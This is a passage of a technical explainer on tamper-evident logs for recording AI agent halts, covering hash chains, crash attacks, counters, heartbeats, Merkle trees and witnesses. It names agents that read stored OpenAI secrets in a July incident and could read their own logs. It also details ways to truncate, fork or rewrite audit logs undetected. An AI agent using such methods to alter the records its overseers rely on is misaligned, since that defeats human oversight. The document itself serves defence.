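Dörre and Ottenhues found three weaknesses, all present since 2012. The worst let an intruder forge entries from any past date. The verification tool accepted entries that were too old for their seal's key, although it rejected those that were too new. An intruder could therefore remove the old seals, rewrite the log and seal it again with the current key, which is what changing keys is meant to prevent.

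The second weakness let an intruder truncate the log. Journald wrote no seal for a period without entries, so the verification tool accepted gaps between seals. An intruder could delete the latest sealed periods and resume logging, and the gap would look like a period in which nothing was logged.

The third involved the indexes that journald uses to speed up searches. The seals didn't cover them, and the verification tool didn't check them thoroughly. By changing an index, an intruder could hide entries from an administrator who filtered the log by service, although the entries were still in the file and the seals were valid.

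Systemd version 255, released in December 2023, fixed the first weakness and most of the second. One gap remained because journald also adds a seal when it shuts down but doesn't change the key. If journald had stopped during the last finished period before a break-in, an intruder could delete the entries it wrote after restarting and then resume logging. A halt often includes a restart, so this gap could affect the entries an investigator most wants.

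The developers merged the two fixes but reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), the public record of the truncation weakness, still marked it as disputed in late October 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from the documentation, where the only stated benefit of sealing was that it could protect journal files from "unnoticed alteration", which is too vague to test.

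Dörre and Ottenhues gave a precise definition and proved that a corrected scheme meets it. The proof models the log as a simple list, so it doesn't cover the indexes. The truncation fix that the developers merged is also weaker than the one in the proof.

### Faults that look like tampering

A hash chain can also fail when nobody has tampered with it. Too many false alarms would teach investigators to ignore real ones.

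Inconsistent serialization is a common cause of mismatched hashes between entries with the same content. To hash an entry, a program first turns its fields into a sequence of bytes, and two programs may do this differently. One may write the time before the halt type and the other after it, or one may write "5" and the other "5.0". The simplest precaution is to store the exact bytes that the writer hashed and to verify those.

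A program that has to rebuild the bytes needs a fixed set of rules. Fernandez's Accountability Proof Block uses RFC 8785, a standard that sorts the field names and prescribes one way to write each number. RFC 8785 treats numbers as standard floating-point values, which can't represent every integer above about nine quadrillion. A time in nanoseconds since 1970 is well above that, so the writer should store it as text.

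Joining an entry's fields carelessly causes the opposite error, in which different entries produce the same bytes. Without separators, action 41 with 2 child processes and action 4 with 12 child processes both become "412". Putting each field's length before it prevents this.

Changing a log's format can cause many false alarms. The waxseal documentation describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hashed data without changing the version label. Every older entry then failed verification. In August 2026, a release of the agent-memory tool beads accidentally changed its database format. When the developers went back to the previous version, it could not open the database unless the safety checks were turned off entirely.

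In waxseal, each entry includes a fingerprint of the format it uses. The verifier reports an entry as "unverifiable" if it doesn't recognise the format, and as "broken" only if the entry fails a check. This distinction is useful, but an intruder might exploit it by giving an altered entry an unknown format label. An investigator should therefore find the software that can read an unverifiable entry before relying on that entry.

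Concurrent writers can split a chain if two processes both read c05a as the latest fingerprint and each appends an entry. The two entries then have the same predecessor, and verification fails. The usual solution is a lock that lets one process read the latest fingerprint and append its entry before another can start. Fernandez tested such a lock with 16 threads that each submitted 50 entries, and all 800 entered the log exactly once. A lock sets the order of entries in the log, which may differ from the order of the events.

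### What tamper tests measure

Fernandez also tested the log that stores Accountability Proof Blocks, which is a keyed chain. The tests used logs of ten entries and five kinds of tampering:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting a middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an authentication code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and updating the second entry to match

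The verifier detected all 500 attempts, 100 of each kind. Repeating each kind of attempt adds little evidence, because a keyed chain that catches one of these changes will catch it practically every time. The tests also left out the two attacks most likely to succeed, which are removing the newest entries and altering the log with access to the key.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a program that logs an agent's actions in a hash chain, groups them into batches of 100, and publishes a combined fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain. The researchers tested it on a log of 10,000 synthetic events, trying four attacks at ten positions each, including the last two events. In a fork, the attacker shows different readers different versions of the log.

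| Attack | Chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The plain chain missed changes to the final event because no later entry depended on it. Batching caught these changes only because the 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the final event was in a finished batch. After a real halt, the last entries will usually be in an unfinished batch. The writer should therefore close the current batch as soon as it records a halt. Batch fingerprints stored only on the captured machine offer limited protection, since an intruder could replace them too. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting truncation after a takeover requires copies on another machine.

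This protection adds little overhead. The full program took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for ordinary text logging. At 50 events a second, it would spend about 2.4 milliseconds of each second on logging. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272, mostly because of the more detailed format, not the cryptography. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the program prepared a batch fingerprint for publication. The researchers suggest submitting the fingerprint in the background.

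High detection rates show that the software catches the attacks the tester included. Journald's verification tool has been able to detect a simple edit to a sealed entry since 2012, but it accepted old entries sealed with a new key until someone thought to test for that attack.

These tests also cannot find events that nobody recorded, and Zhao proves that no seal can detect them. Each test alters a finished log, so it cannot cover a failed stop that the harness never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design.

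Some losses can be detected if the sender numbers its entries before sending them. An entry lost on the way then leaves a gap in the sequence, which becomes visible as soon as a later entry arrives. If the log instead assigns numbers on arrival, the lost entry leaves no gap. The waxseal library also counts the entries it fails to write, and it reports "not measured" separately from zero.

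## Telling a crash from a cover-up

A gap in the numbering can show that entries are missing from the end of a log, but not why. A power failure destroys the newest entries because they were still in memory. Someone hiding an action would delete the same entries because they describe what just happened.

After a power failure, the recovery program has to accept a log with a damaged or missing tail, or every crash would end the log. But a program that checks for tampering has to treat the same log as suspicious. A strict check raises false alarms. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) explains that harmless crashes typically cause integrity checks to fail because they destroy entries or authentication codes that existed only in memory. A lenient check lets an intruder delete recent entries and then crash the machine so that the gap looks accidental. Both crashes and tampering are common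 enough to plan for. The paper notes that crashes happen often, and cites a finding that analysts saw signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated.

### The crash attack

Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, formally defined this problem as the crash attack. According to Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, they showed that all existing secure logging schemes were vulnerable to it. Even schemes with forward integrity were vulnerable. Their changing keys would normally reveal that a log had been shortened, but an intruder can delete the current key and a genuine crash can destroy it too, so a missing key doesn't show which one happened.

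The definition depends on how much damage an ordinary crash could cause. Suppose a crash can destroy at most c entries. A verifier who finds n entries then treats entries n − c + 1 to n + c as expendable, because the crash may have damaged the last c entries in the file or lost up to c later ones. A crash cannot explain a missing or altered entry outside that range. The intruder wins if the recovery program accepts a log with such a change, or accepts an old state of the log as the current one.

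The value of c can be large. Avizheh and colleagues measured a maximum of 500 events a second on their computer and allowed for data staying in memory for 30 seconds, which makes c 15,000 entries. At 50 entries a second, the same delay gives 1,500. In the invented halt, the order and its confirmation came less than three seconds apart, so a scheme could lose both, and with them the entire halt record, while still meeting the definition.

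Flushing halt entries immediately keeps the order and the confirmation out of the expendable range. The log's first entry should also state the flushing rule, so that years later a verifier can still calculate c. Measuring c on a lightly loaded machine may underestimate it because, as Yuan points out in *Faster Yet Safer*, the delay on Linux between an event and the moment its entry becomes tamper-proof grows with system load.

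### Getting entries off the machine

The most direct defence is to shorten the time in which an intruder can reach the only copy of an entry. *PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that keeps security alerts in a sealed buffer while they wait on a machine for delivery. The buffer encrypts each message and gives it forward integrity, so an intruder who arrives a moment later can destroy the buffer but can't read or forge the messages already in it.

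PillarBox can also conceal whether the machine has raised an alert. This makes a crash attack less attractive, because an intruder can't tell whether there is an alert to cover up.

The method assumes that the machine seals the message before the intruder takes control, and that the intruder can't reach the receiver. The intruder can still prevent delivery by cutting the connection or crashing the machine, so the receiver has to know when to expect messages and report when one is missing. Bowers and colleagues tested PillarBox on alerts about attacks on the sending machine itself, and reported minimal overhead.

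HARDLOG moves the log to a separate device. The prototype used a small computer board connected by USB. Before the monitored machine starts a program or changes a user's permissions, it waits until the device has every entry so far. The device receives entries about other events within 15 milliseconds. Existing systems often hold entries for tens of seconds, and an intruder needs only a few hundred milliseconds to alter them. The prototype slowed a range of ordinary programs by 6.3% on average.

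HARDLOG can therefore lose only the last few milliseconds of routine entries in a crash, and it has no integrity check that a crash could break. The design requires extra hardware for each machine and assumes that nobody can compromise the device or attack it physically. It gives little protection against an operator who owns the device.

An operating-system audit log may record every file access, and a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second, so Ahmad and colleagues decided against waiting for every entry. An agent's log is much smaller. In their measurements, sending one 512-byte block over USB 3.0 took about 90 microseconds, so sending 50 entries a second would take about 4.5 milliseconds of each second. That delay is acceptable for a halt log, at least with a local device.

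### Scattering entries so that deletion leaves a pattern

If entries have to stay on the machine, another defence is to hide which ones are new. Blass and Noubir's scheme, SLiC, does this in three steps:

1. The writer starts the file with dummy entries in random order.
2. It encrypts and authenticates each new entry, then changes the key.
3. It picks a random position in the file, puts the new entry there and moves the entry it displaced to the end.

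The verifier has the initial key and the starting value for the random choices, so it can replay them all and work out where each entry belongs and which entries were being written or moved just before a crash. An intruder can't tell new entries from old ones, so will probably delete some that no crash could have affected. Suppose a crash could explain damage to 200 entries in a log of 10,000. If an intruder deleted five entries at random, the chance that all five would be among those 200 is about three in a billion.

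SLiC makes a log slow to write and awkward to search. Each new entry needs two disk writes, and a reader has to recover the whole file before searching it. When Avizheh and colleagues logged about a million events, SLiC took roughly 95 seconds and plain text took 2. Blass and Noubir reported a smaller slowdown, by a factor of 20. The difference may be due to different hardware or a different way of changing the keys.

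The security flaw that Avizheh and colleagues found is more serious. SLiC assumes that the intruder sees the log file only once, at the takeover, but Avizheh and colleagues considered an insider who can see it after every new entry. That insider doesn't need to know where any entry is, because an earlier copy of the file is a valid log. If the insider restores the old copy and deletes the current keys, the machine looks as it might after a real crash. An agent that can read its own log files is in much the same position, and many of the July agents could read theirs.

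Blass and Noubir (2019), in *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs*, instead restore the missing entries. The logging program uses the XOR operation to combine each entry with the contents of several cells in a table, typically five. Applying XOR twice with the same entry cancels that entry out, so if the recovery program has all but one of the entries in a cell, it can remove them to obtain the missing one. A log of n entries can survive the loss of up to about √n of them, or 100 out of 10,000, and the table is only 12% larger than the plain log.

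Within that limit, the recovery program can treat altered cells as lost and rebuild the entries without determining whether a crash or an intruder did the damage. But the last few entries before a power cut usually never reach the drive in any form, so no code can restore them.

### Two keys that change at different rates

Avizheh and colleagues proved that no scheme can stop the watching insider if the verifier can rely only on its own secret key. Their solution needs a small protected memory for the machine's current keys. Nobody can read this memory during normal operation, but an intruder can read and change it after taking over the machine.

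The log stays in order and in plain text. One key changes with every entry, and a second, slower key changes at random points, on average once every m entries. After a crash, the verifier recalculates both sequences and lists the slow keys that could plausibly be in the protected memory. In the paper's example, 11 entries remain and a crash could have destroyed 4, so the memory could plausibly hold only the slow key in use at entry 11 or its replacement, which is due within the next 4 entries. If the memory holds any other key, or none, the recovery program rejects the log.

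Suppose an intruder removes the c expendable entries and ℓ more, and leaves the slow key alone. The chance of success is at most:

(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

The brackets around c/m mean the result is rounded down. In the researchers' test, c and m were both 16,384, so the second factor was one half. By this formula, an intruder could remove 32,768 entries, just over a minute of logging at full speed, and escape detection up to 18% of the time. The chance falls below 1% only once the intruder removes about 80,000 entries.

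Smaller values of c and m help, but they make false alarms more likely. If both were 5, removing 25 entries would succeed at most 0.6% of the time. But a genuine crash would have up to a one-in-five chance of happening while the slow key is changing, when the machine may lose that key. Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slow keys that change at different rates, since a crash is unlikely to destroy them all.

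The scheme is faster than SLiC, taking about 40 seconds to log the same million events. Even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it logged around 3,200 events a second. However, the protected memory it needs is harder to provide, and the scheme still gives no guarantee about the last c entries.

### Counters that cannot go backwards

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that software can increase but never decrease. Many computers have a security chip that provides one. If the writer raises the counter with every entry, a log that ends at 1,040 when the counter is at 1,052 has entries missing. An intruder can't hide this by restoring an old copy of the log or deleting the keys, because the counter keeps its newer value.

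The verifier has to get the counter reading from the chip itself, signed together with a fresh random number, because a compromised machine could otherwise supply an old reading. An intruder who can raise the counter can make an honest log look as if someone had shortened it, so a high reading alone doesn't prove that the missing entries existed.

Counters can be slow, and repeated writing can wear out their memory. If a chip could tolerate 100,000 increases, a log that raised the counter for each of 50 entries a second would use them up in 33 minutes. The writer may have to raise the counter only once per batch of entries. With batches of 100, an intruder could remove up to 99 of the newest entries without contradicting the counter. The writer should therefore also raise it immediately after any halt entry. Some chips save the count only occasionally and skip ahead after a power failure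 to avoid repeating a value, so the verifier needs to know how large that skip can be.

### The order of updates

A log with changing keys and a counter stores its state in several places, and a crash can leave them inconsistent. For example, the *secure-logging* module for syslog-ng, a common logging program, uses a key file and a separate file for an authentication code in addition to the log. If the logging program always updates the parts in the same order, a crash can produce only certain mismatches, which the recovery program can recognize.

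A sensible order for entry 1,041 is:

1. Write the entry and its authentication tag, then flush them.
2. Raise the counter from 1,040 to 1,041.
3. Save and flush the next key, K₁₀₄₂, then erase K₁₀₄₁.
4. Acknowledge the entry.

| Power fails | Log ends at | Counter | Key on the machine | What recovery should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During step 1 | 1,040, perhaps with a torn 1,041 | 1,040 | K₁₀₄₁ | Ordinary crash; nobody received an acknowledgement for 1,041 |
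| Between steps 1 and 2 | 1,041 | 1,040 | K₁₀₄₁ | Entry saved; complete steps 2 and 3 |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | 1,041 | 1,041 | K₁₀₄₁ | Entry saved; complete step 3 |
| During step 3 | 1,041 | 1,041 | K₁₀₄₁ and K₁₀₄₂ | Entry saved; erase K₁₀₄₁ |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | 1,041 | 1,041 | K₁₀₄₂ | Entry saved; the sender may submit it again |

In the three middle cases, the old key survived the crash, and someone could have used it to forge entry 1,041. The recovery program should record that possibility.

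With this order, a power failure alone can't leave the log behind the counter unless the drive ignores a flush or the counter skips ahead. It also can't leave the machine without a key. Avizheh and colleagues warn that an operating system may delete an old key before it has saved the new one, so step 3 needs its own flush.

Raising the counter before writing the entry would be a mistake. A real crash between the two steps would leave the counter one ahead of the log, so an intruder could delete the newest entry, which after a halt may be the order to stop, and blame the mismatch on a crash.

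### Example: entries up to 1,040, a heartbeat for 1,052

A remote heartbeat that includes the latest sequence number does a similar job without special hardware. It requires a working network, a key to authenticate the messages and a receiver that the intruder can't control.

Suppose a machine writes two entries a second and has no hardware counter. After a restart, its log is intact up to entry 1,040. A receiver elsewhere holds an authenticated heartbeat from 14:02:09 stating that entry 1,052 existed. If the writer was honest when it sent the heartbeat, three things follow:

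- At least 12 entries, 1,041 to 1,052, are missing.
- The writer was still running about six seconds after it created entry 1,040.
- The log on the machine is not the latest version.

The heartbeat doesn't show what the missing entries contained or whether more followed. It also doesn't show whether a crash, a faulty drive, a restored backup or a deliberate deletion caused the loss. Even the silence after 14:02:09 may mean only that the network failed.

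The flushing rule can help show whether a crash explains the missing entries. If the writer flushed every 100 milliseconds, a crash should have lost one entry at most, so 12 missing entries suggest deletion, a restored backup or a drive that ignored flushes. If the operating system controlled the timing, a 30-second delay could lose 60 entries, and losing 12 would be unremarkable. Each heartbeat should therefore include the numbers of the newest entry created and the newest entry flushed. A heartbeat with "created 1,052, flushed 1,040" is consistent with losing 12 entries in a crash, but one with "created 1,052, flushed 1,052" is not, unless the storage failed.

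The interval between heartbeats determines how much could have happened after the last one.

| | Heartbeat every second | Heartbeat every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous heartbeat | Entry 1,050 | Entry 932 |
| Heartbeats sent after entry 1,040 | About six | One |
| Later entries that could be missing without trace | About 2 | About 120 |
| Uncertainty about when the writer stopped | About a second | About a minute |
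| Messages a day | 86,400 | 1,440 |

If the writer sends a heartbeat every minute, an entire halt could happen between two heartbeats. If an intruder then deleted only the entries after 1,052, the log would still match the receiver's records. Even if regular heartbeats are infrequent, the writer should send an extra one as soon as it has flushed a halt order, and another after the confirmation.

### Classifying a damaged tail

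In the table, c is again the largest number of entries that an ordinary crash could destroy under the log's flushing rule. If several rows apply, the investigator should use the highest.

| What recovery finds | Classification | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged or missing entry that is too old to be expendable | Not explained by a crash: tampering or a failing drive | Copy and test the drive; compare a second writer's record |
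| The log ends before an entry that a heartbeat lists as flushed | Not explained by a crash: deletion, a restored backup or a storage fault | Look for restored backups; test whether the drive obeys flushes |
| A heartbeat shows that more than c entries are missing | Not explained by a crash, if c is correct | Check the flushing rule and the load at the time |
| The log ends before the hardware counter, beyond any known skip | Suspicious: deletion, a storage fault or a falsely raised counter | Look for heartbeats or other evidence that the entries existed |
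| No key remains, although the writer saves each new key before erasing the old | Suspicious: deletion or a storage fault | Treat the end of the log as untrusted |
| Up to c entries are missing, and no evidence shows that they were flushed | A crash is possible, but so is deletion | Get the missing events from a second writer |
| One torn entry, with the counter and the last heartbeat matching the entry before it | Consistent with a crash | Keep the damaged bytes and record the repair |
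| No counter reading and no outside record | Undetermined | Record it as undetermined, not as a crash |

A log can be "consistent with a crash" even if someone caused the crash deliberately. An intruder who brings the machine down before the writer flushes its last entries doesn't have to delete anything, and the log will look the same as it would after an accident. An investigator should therefore also find out what brought the machine down, preferably from the hypervisor's log or another record kept outside the machine.

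## Keeping copies where the system cannot reach them

Most ways of checking a damaged log depend on data copied off the machine before the halt. An operator needs both a full copy of the log, which preserves the entries, and an anchor, which shows only whether the entries have changed. An anchor is a copy of the log head that the logging machine can't alter.

### Append-only storage

The easiest protection to set up is a file attribute. On Linux, an administrator can mark a log file as append-only with one command, and the operating system then blocks attempts to overwrite, shorten or delete it. This prevents an agent with only write access to the file from altering existing entries. It usually also stops an agent with administrator rights inside a Docker container, because Docker by default withholds the privilege needed to remove the mark. An administrator of the machine itself can remove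 the mark quickly.

A remote log server keeps the entries on another machine and gives the writer append-only access. An intruder on the writer's machine can send false entries or stop sending any, but can't alter those that have already arrived. The server's administrators can alter them, so the two machines need separate administrators and passwords. If the log server's password had been among the stored OpenAI secrets that agents read in July, the agents would have had it too.

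Cloud object storage holds files that a customer uploads whole. With a retention lock, the provider refuses to delete or overwrite a file before a set date. The writer uploads each batch of entries as a new file, since it can't add to an old one. In Amazon's service, users with a special permission can lift a lock set in governance mode, but nobody in the customer's organisation can lift one set in compliance mode, short of closing the whole account. Under either lock, someone with ordinary access may be able to upload a newer version under the same name, or add a marker that hides the old one, so an investigator should ask for every version. If the operator encrypted the files with its own key, destroying the key has the same effect as deleting them.

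Write-once media, such as recordable discs and some tapes, physically prevent software from erasing their contents. Someone with physical access can still destroy a disc or replace it with a newly recorded one.

A one-way network link, or data diode, commonly has an optical transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so an intruder on the sending side can't use it to log in to the receiving machine. But the receiver can't send acknowledgements back, so the sender can't tell whether an entry arrived. The link therefore doesn't suit an agent that has to wait until an entry is safe before it acts. The link works better for a second copy, with each entry sent more than once and numbered in sequence so the receiver can detect losses.

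| Storage | Who can still delete entries | Who can block new ones | Strongest adversary it resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| File attribute | Administrators of the machine | The same people, or anyone who can fill the disk | An agent that can write to the log file |
| Remote log server | Administrators of the server | Anyone who controls the sending machine or the network | An administrator on the agent's machine |
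| Object storage in compliance mode | The provider, or a customer who closes the account | Anyone who controls the sending machine or the account | An administrator on the agent's machine, and to some extent the operator |
| Write-once media | Anyone who can reach the disc or tape | Anyone who controls the recorder | An administrator on the agent's machine |
| One-way link | Administrators of the receiving machine | Anyone who controls the sending machine or can cut the cable | An administrator on the agent's machine |

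Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Outsiders need more, because an append-only log inside the operator's own trust domain still requires readers to trust the operator (Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*). To reduce that reliance, the operator has to give outsiders a log head before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

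### Merkle trees

A log head from a plain hash chain is awkward for an outsider to use. To check one old entry against it, the outsider needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint remains. Here is a tree for a log of eight entries:

```
                   f1-8 (root)
              /                 \
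          f1-4                   f5-8
         /     \                /     \
     f1-2      f3-4         f5-6      f7-8
     /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
    f1  f2    f3  f4       f5  f6    f7  f8
```

The bottom row holds the fingerprints of the entries; for example, f7 = H(e₇). Each value above is the hash of the two values directly below it; for example, f7-8 = H(f7 ‖ f8). The root at the top depends on all eight entries and serves as the log head.

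Suppose entry 7 is the order to stop the agent, and a regulator already has the root. The operator can prove that the order is in the log by sending the entry and three fingerprints: f8, f5-6 and f1-4. The regulator then computes:

1. f7 = H(e₇)
2. f7-8 = H(f7 ‖ f8)
3. f5-8 = H(f5-6 ‖ f7-8)
4. root = H(f1-4 ‖ f5-8)

If the result matches the regulator's copy of the root, the entry was in the log when the operator computed that root. This is an inclusion proof. With SHA-256, each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so the proof's three fingerprints take 96 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one fingerprint. A proof for a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. At Agent Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, the log itself would take about half a gigabyte.

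A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator received an earlier root when the log had six entries. That root was H(f1-4 ‖ f5-6). The operator now sends f1-4, f5-6 and f7-8, and the regulator makes two calculations:

- H(f1-4 ‖ f5-6), which should equal the old root
- H(f1-4 ‖ H(f5-6 ‖ f7-8)), which should equal the new one

If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same places. For a million entries, this proof also takes about 20 fingerprints.

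A halt can leave a batch partly filled, and implementations handle this differently. Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last fingerprint to fill the tree, so a batch of three entries has the same root as a batch of four in which the last entry appears twice. A verifier that checks the sequence numbers would detect the repeat.

An inclusion proof also lets an operator show one entry without revealing the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys. But the operator may disclose only the entries that favour it. An investigator of a halt should therefore ask for an unbroken run of sequence numbers, from well before the order to halt to the decision on resuming.

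### From timestamps to Certificate Transparency

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, addresses the problem of a dishonest record-keeper. Someone could bribe a service that dates documents to put an old date on a new one. Haber and Stornetta proposed that customers send only a fingerprint of each document, and that the service include part of the previous customer's certificate in each new one. To backdate a document, the service would have to fit it between certificates that other customers already held. Haber and Stornetta later combined fingerprints in Merkle trees, and their company, Surety, began to print a weekly fingerprint in the *New York Times*. To change the printed fingerprint, someone would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

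Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied trees to event logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that the party keeping the log was untrustworthy and that auditors would repeatedly ask it for both kinds of proof. In a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event was present, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers published as an internet standard in 2013, put the idea into wide use. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, where a site's owner can look for certificates it never requested.

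Somebody has to check these logs because data can go missing from them. In July 2025, Cloudflare withdrew a group of new logs from consideration by Chrome because one of them was missing data, as Valenta (2025) announced in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*. A member of the Chrome team credited Andrew Ayer, an outside researcher, with discovering the problem.

Public logs are also not permanent. In *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, McPherrin (2026) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would shut down its log sections for 2025 because the certificates in them had expired. Volunteers save some retired logs. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* describes packing one with about 91 million entries into six files, with the data needed to verify each. An operator that posts halt records to a public log should keep its own copies of the signed log head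 and the inclusion proofs, since the log may be gone by the time of a lawsuit.

### Different histories for different readers

A consistency proof compares two roots that the same reader has seen, so it does not protect against an operator that shows different readers different versions of the log. Suppose two versions agree up to entry 6, but entry 7 is an operator's order to stop in the regulator's version and a crash in the injured company's. New entries are added to each version normally, and both readers receive valid proofs. *Fortress* (2026) calls this a split-view or forking attack.

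The two readers would discover the fraud if they compared roots for the same number of entries. *Fortress* explains that this is difficult in a messaging service because users' messages to one another pass through the server they want to audit. A regulator and an injured company can telephone each other, but they may not know about each other, and they may not think to compare roots until years later.

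*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) gives the job to witnesses, which are independent services that countersign log heads. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the procedure:

1. The log sends the witness its new signed head, the number of entries at the last head the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the earlier number of entries with its own records.
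3. It checks the consistency proof.
4. It saves the new head, then returns a countersignature with the time.

In the example, a witness that has countersigned the regulator's version at eight entries will reject the company's version. If the operator submits the company's version as a log of eight entries, its root differs from the one the witness countersigned. If the operator claims that the last head had only six entries, the number doesn't match the witness's records. If the operator adds a ninth entry first, no valid consistency proof exists. The company therefore never receives a countersigned head for its version and should refuse the log.

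The witness has to check each new head and save it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass the check, and the slower one could overwrite a newer head with an older one.

A single witness can confirm only that it has seen one growing history. An operator could show one history to witness A and a different one to witness B, so readers should require countersignatures from several witnesses. If a reader accepts any head with k of N countersignatures, two conflicting heads can both qualify only if at least 2k − N witnesses sign both. If three of five must sign, one dishonest witness is enough to make this possible. Requiring four of five raises that number to three, but any two offline witnesses can then prevent a head from qualifying.

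A witness doesn't normally read the entries, so it will countersign a halt record even if the record is false. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) suggests that witnesses also run quick automatic checks on what they sign. If the operator let it see the relevant entries, a witness for halt records could check that a confirmation follows every order to stop. It should still countersign a suspicious head and raise a separate alarm, because refusing would leave the most suspicious entries without a countersignature.

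Few public witnesses exist so far. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers built for witnessing. One Google team, TrustFabric, runs the network, and transparency.dev counts it as one reputation. An AI operator would get more independent evidence from three witnesses run separately by its regulator, insurer and main customer.

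### Four places for an anchor

An operator can send its log head to a timestamp authority, a service that signs a fingerprint together with the time. It can instead enter the log head in a public transparency log, write it to a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly), or send it to a counterparty, which is anyone whose interests differ from the operator's, such as a customer or an insurer.

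The table draws on Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't include counterparties, so the counterparty column adapts their closest case, a signed fingerprint that the operator delivers to someone else.

| | Timestamp authority | Transparency log | Counterparty | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader has to trust | The authority's key and clock | The log's operator, less so with witnesses | That the counterparty kept the head and isn't colluding | That the chain stays available and final |
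| What the parties agree on beforehand | Which authority | Which log | Who receives the heads, and the operator's public key | Nothing, according to the paper |
| Who can check | Anyone with the authority's certificate | Anyone with the proof | Anyone with the signed head and the public key | Anyone with the entry and the proof |
| If the operator disappears | Survives if others have copies | Survives if others have copies | Survives if delivered | The anchor survives |
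| Cost | Low | Low | Negligible | Medium |

The counterparty option should be used more often. A daily email with a signed log head is enough to start. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a more formal version, in which one log records the roots of another. The first log signs its roots, so the second log's operator can't fabricate them to incriminate the first. In return, the first log's operator gets a signed promise that the second log will include those roots. An operator and its counterparty should likewise exchange signatures, so that neither can later deny what it sent or received.

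Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. The July attack was such a case, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and no chance to choose an anchor before they began.

"Nothing" is a slight overstatement, because a reader has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and the paper leaves the operator to announce this separately. An operator that secretly used two accounts could anchor a different history with each and later reveal only the convenient one. The operator should therefore publish the account before the agent starts work. The paper's comparison of the alternatives is also only theoretical, since its experiments didn't include a timestamp authority or a transparency log.

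Each of these anchors shows that a record existed by a certain time. Brömme adds that the order of anchors on a blockchain may reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events, so sequence numbers are still needed to establish whether the instruction to stop came before the crash. The writer can also show that an entry was written after a certain time by including a recent public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the fingerprint of the newest block on a blockchain.

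### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time since the last anchor, during which an intruder could still rewrite recorded entries without detection. Its length depends on the size of each batch and the speed of the log. At 10 events a second and 100 events per anchor:

100 events ÷ 10 events per second = 10 seconds

Posting delay adds to the time that entries are exposed. If an anchor takes five seconds to become final, the first entry in a batch is exposed for about 15 seconds and the last for about five. An intruder with full control of the machine could rewrite up to 150 entries just before an anchor takes effect.

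At this rate the log produces 864,000 events and 8,640 anchors a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work per anchor across 100 transactions on a test network, then assumed a fee level and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency. Under these assumptions, an anchor costs $6.89 on Ethereum itself and about $0.0023 on a layer-2 network, which handles transactions and settles them in batches on Ethereum.

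| Events per anchor | Time to fill a batch | Anchors a day | Daily cost, layer 2 | Daily cost, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 86,400 | $198.29 | $594,864 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 8,640 | $19.83 | $59,486 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 864 | $1.98 | $5,949 |

Fees change constantly, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. With a five-second posting delay, anchoring every 10 events instead of every 100 costs ten times as much and only shortens the longest exposure from 15 seconds to 6. A 10-second batch, at roughly $20 a day, seems a reasonable compromise for an agent that can do real damage.

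The calculation assumes a steady flow of events. An agent that waits overnight for a person's approval may write only one heartbeat every 10 seconds, so 100 events would take nearly 17 minutes. The writer should therefore post an anchor after 100 events or 10 seconds, whichever comes first.

After a halt, the last batch may never fill, so without a time limit the halt record could remain unanchored indefinitely. The people who ordered the halt, or failed to order it in time, would have hours to change the record.

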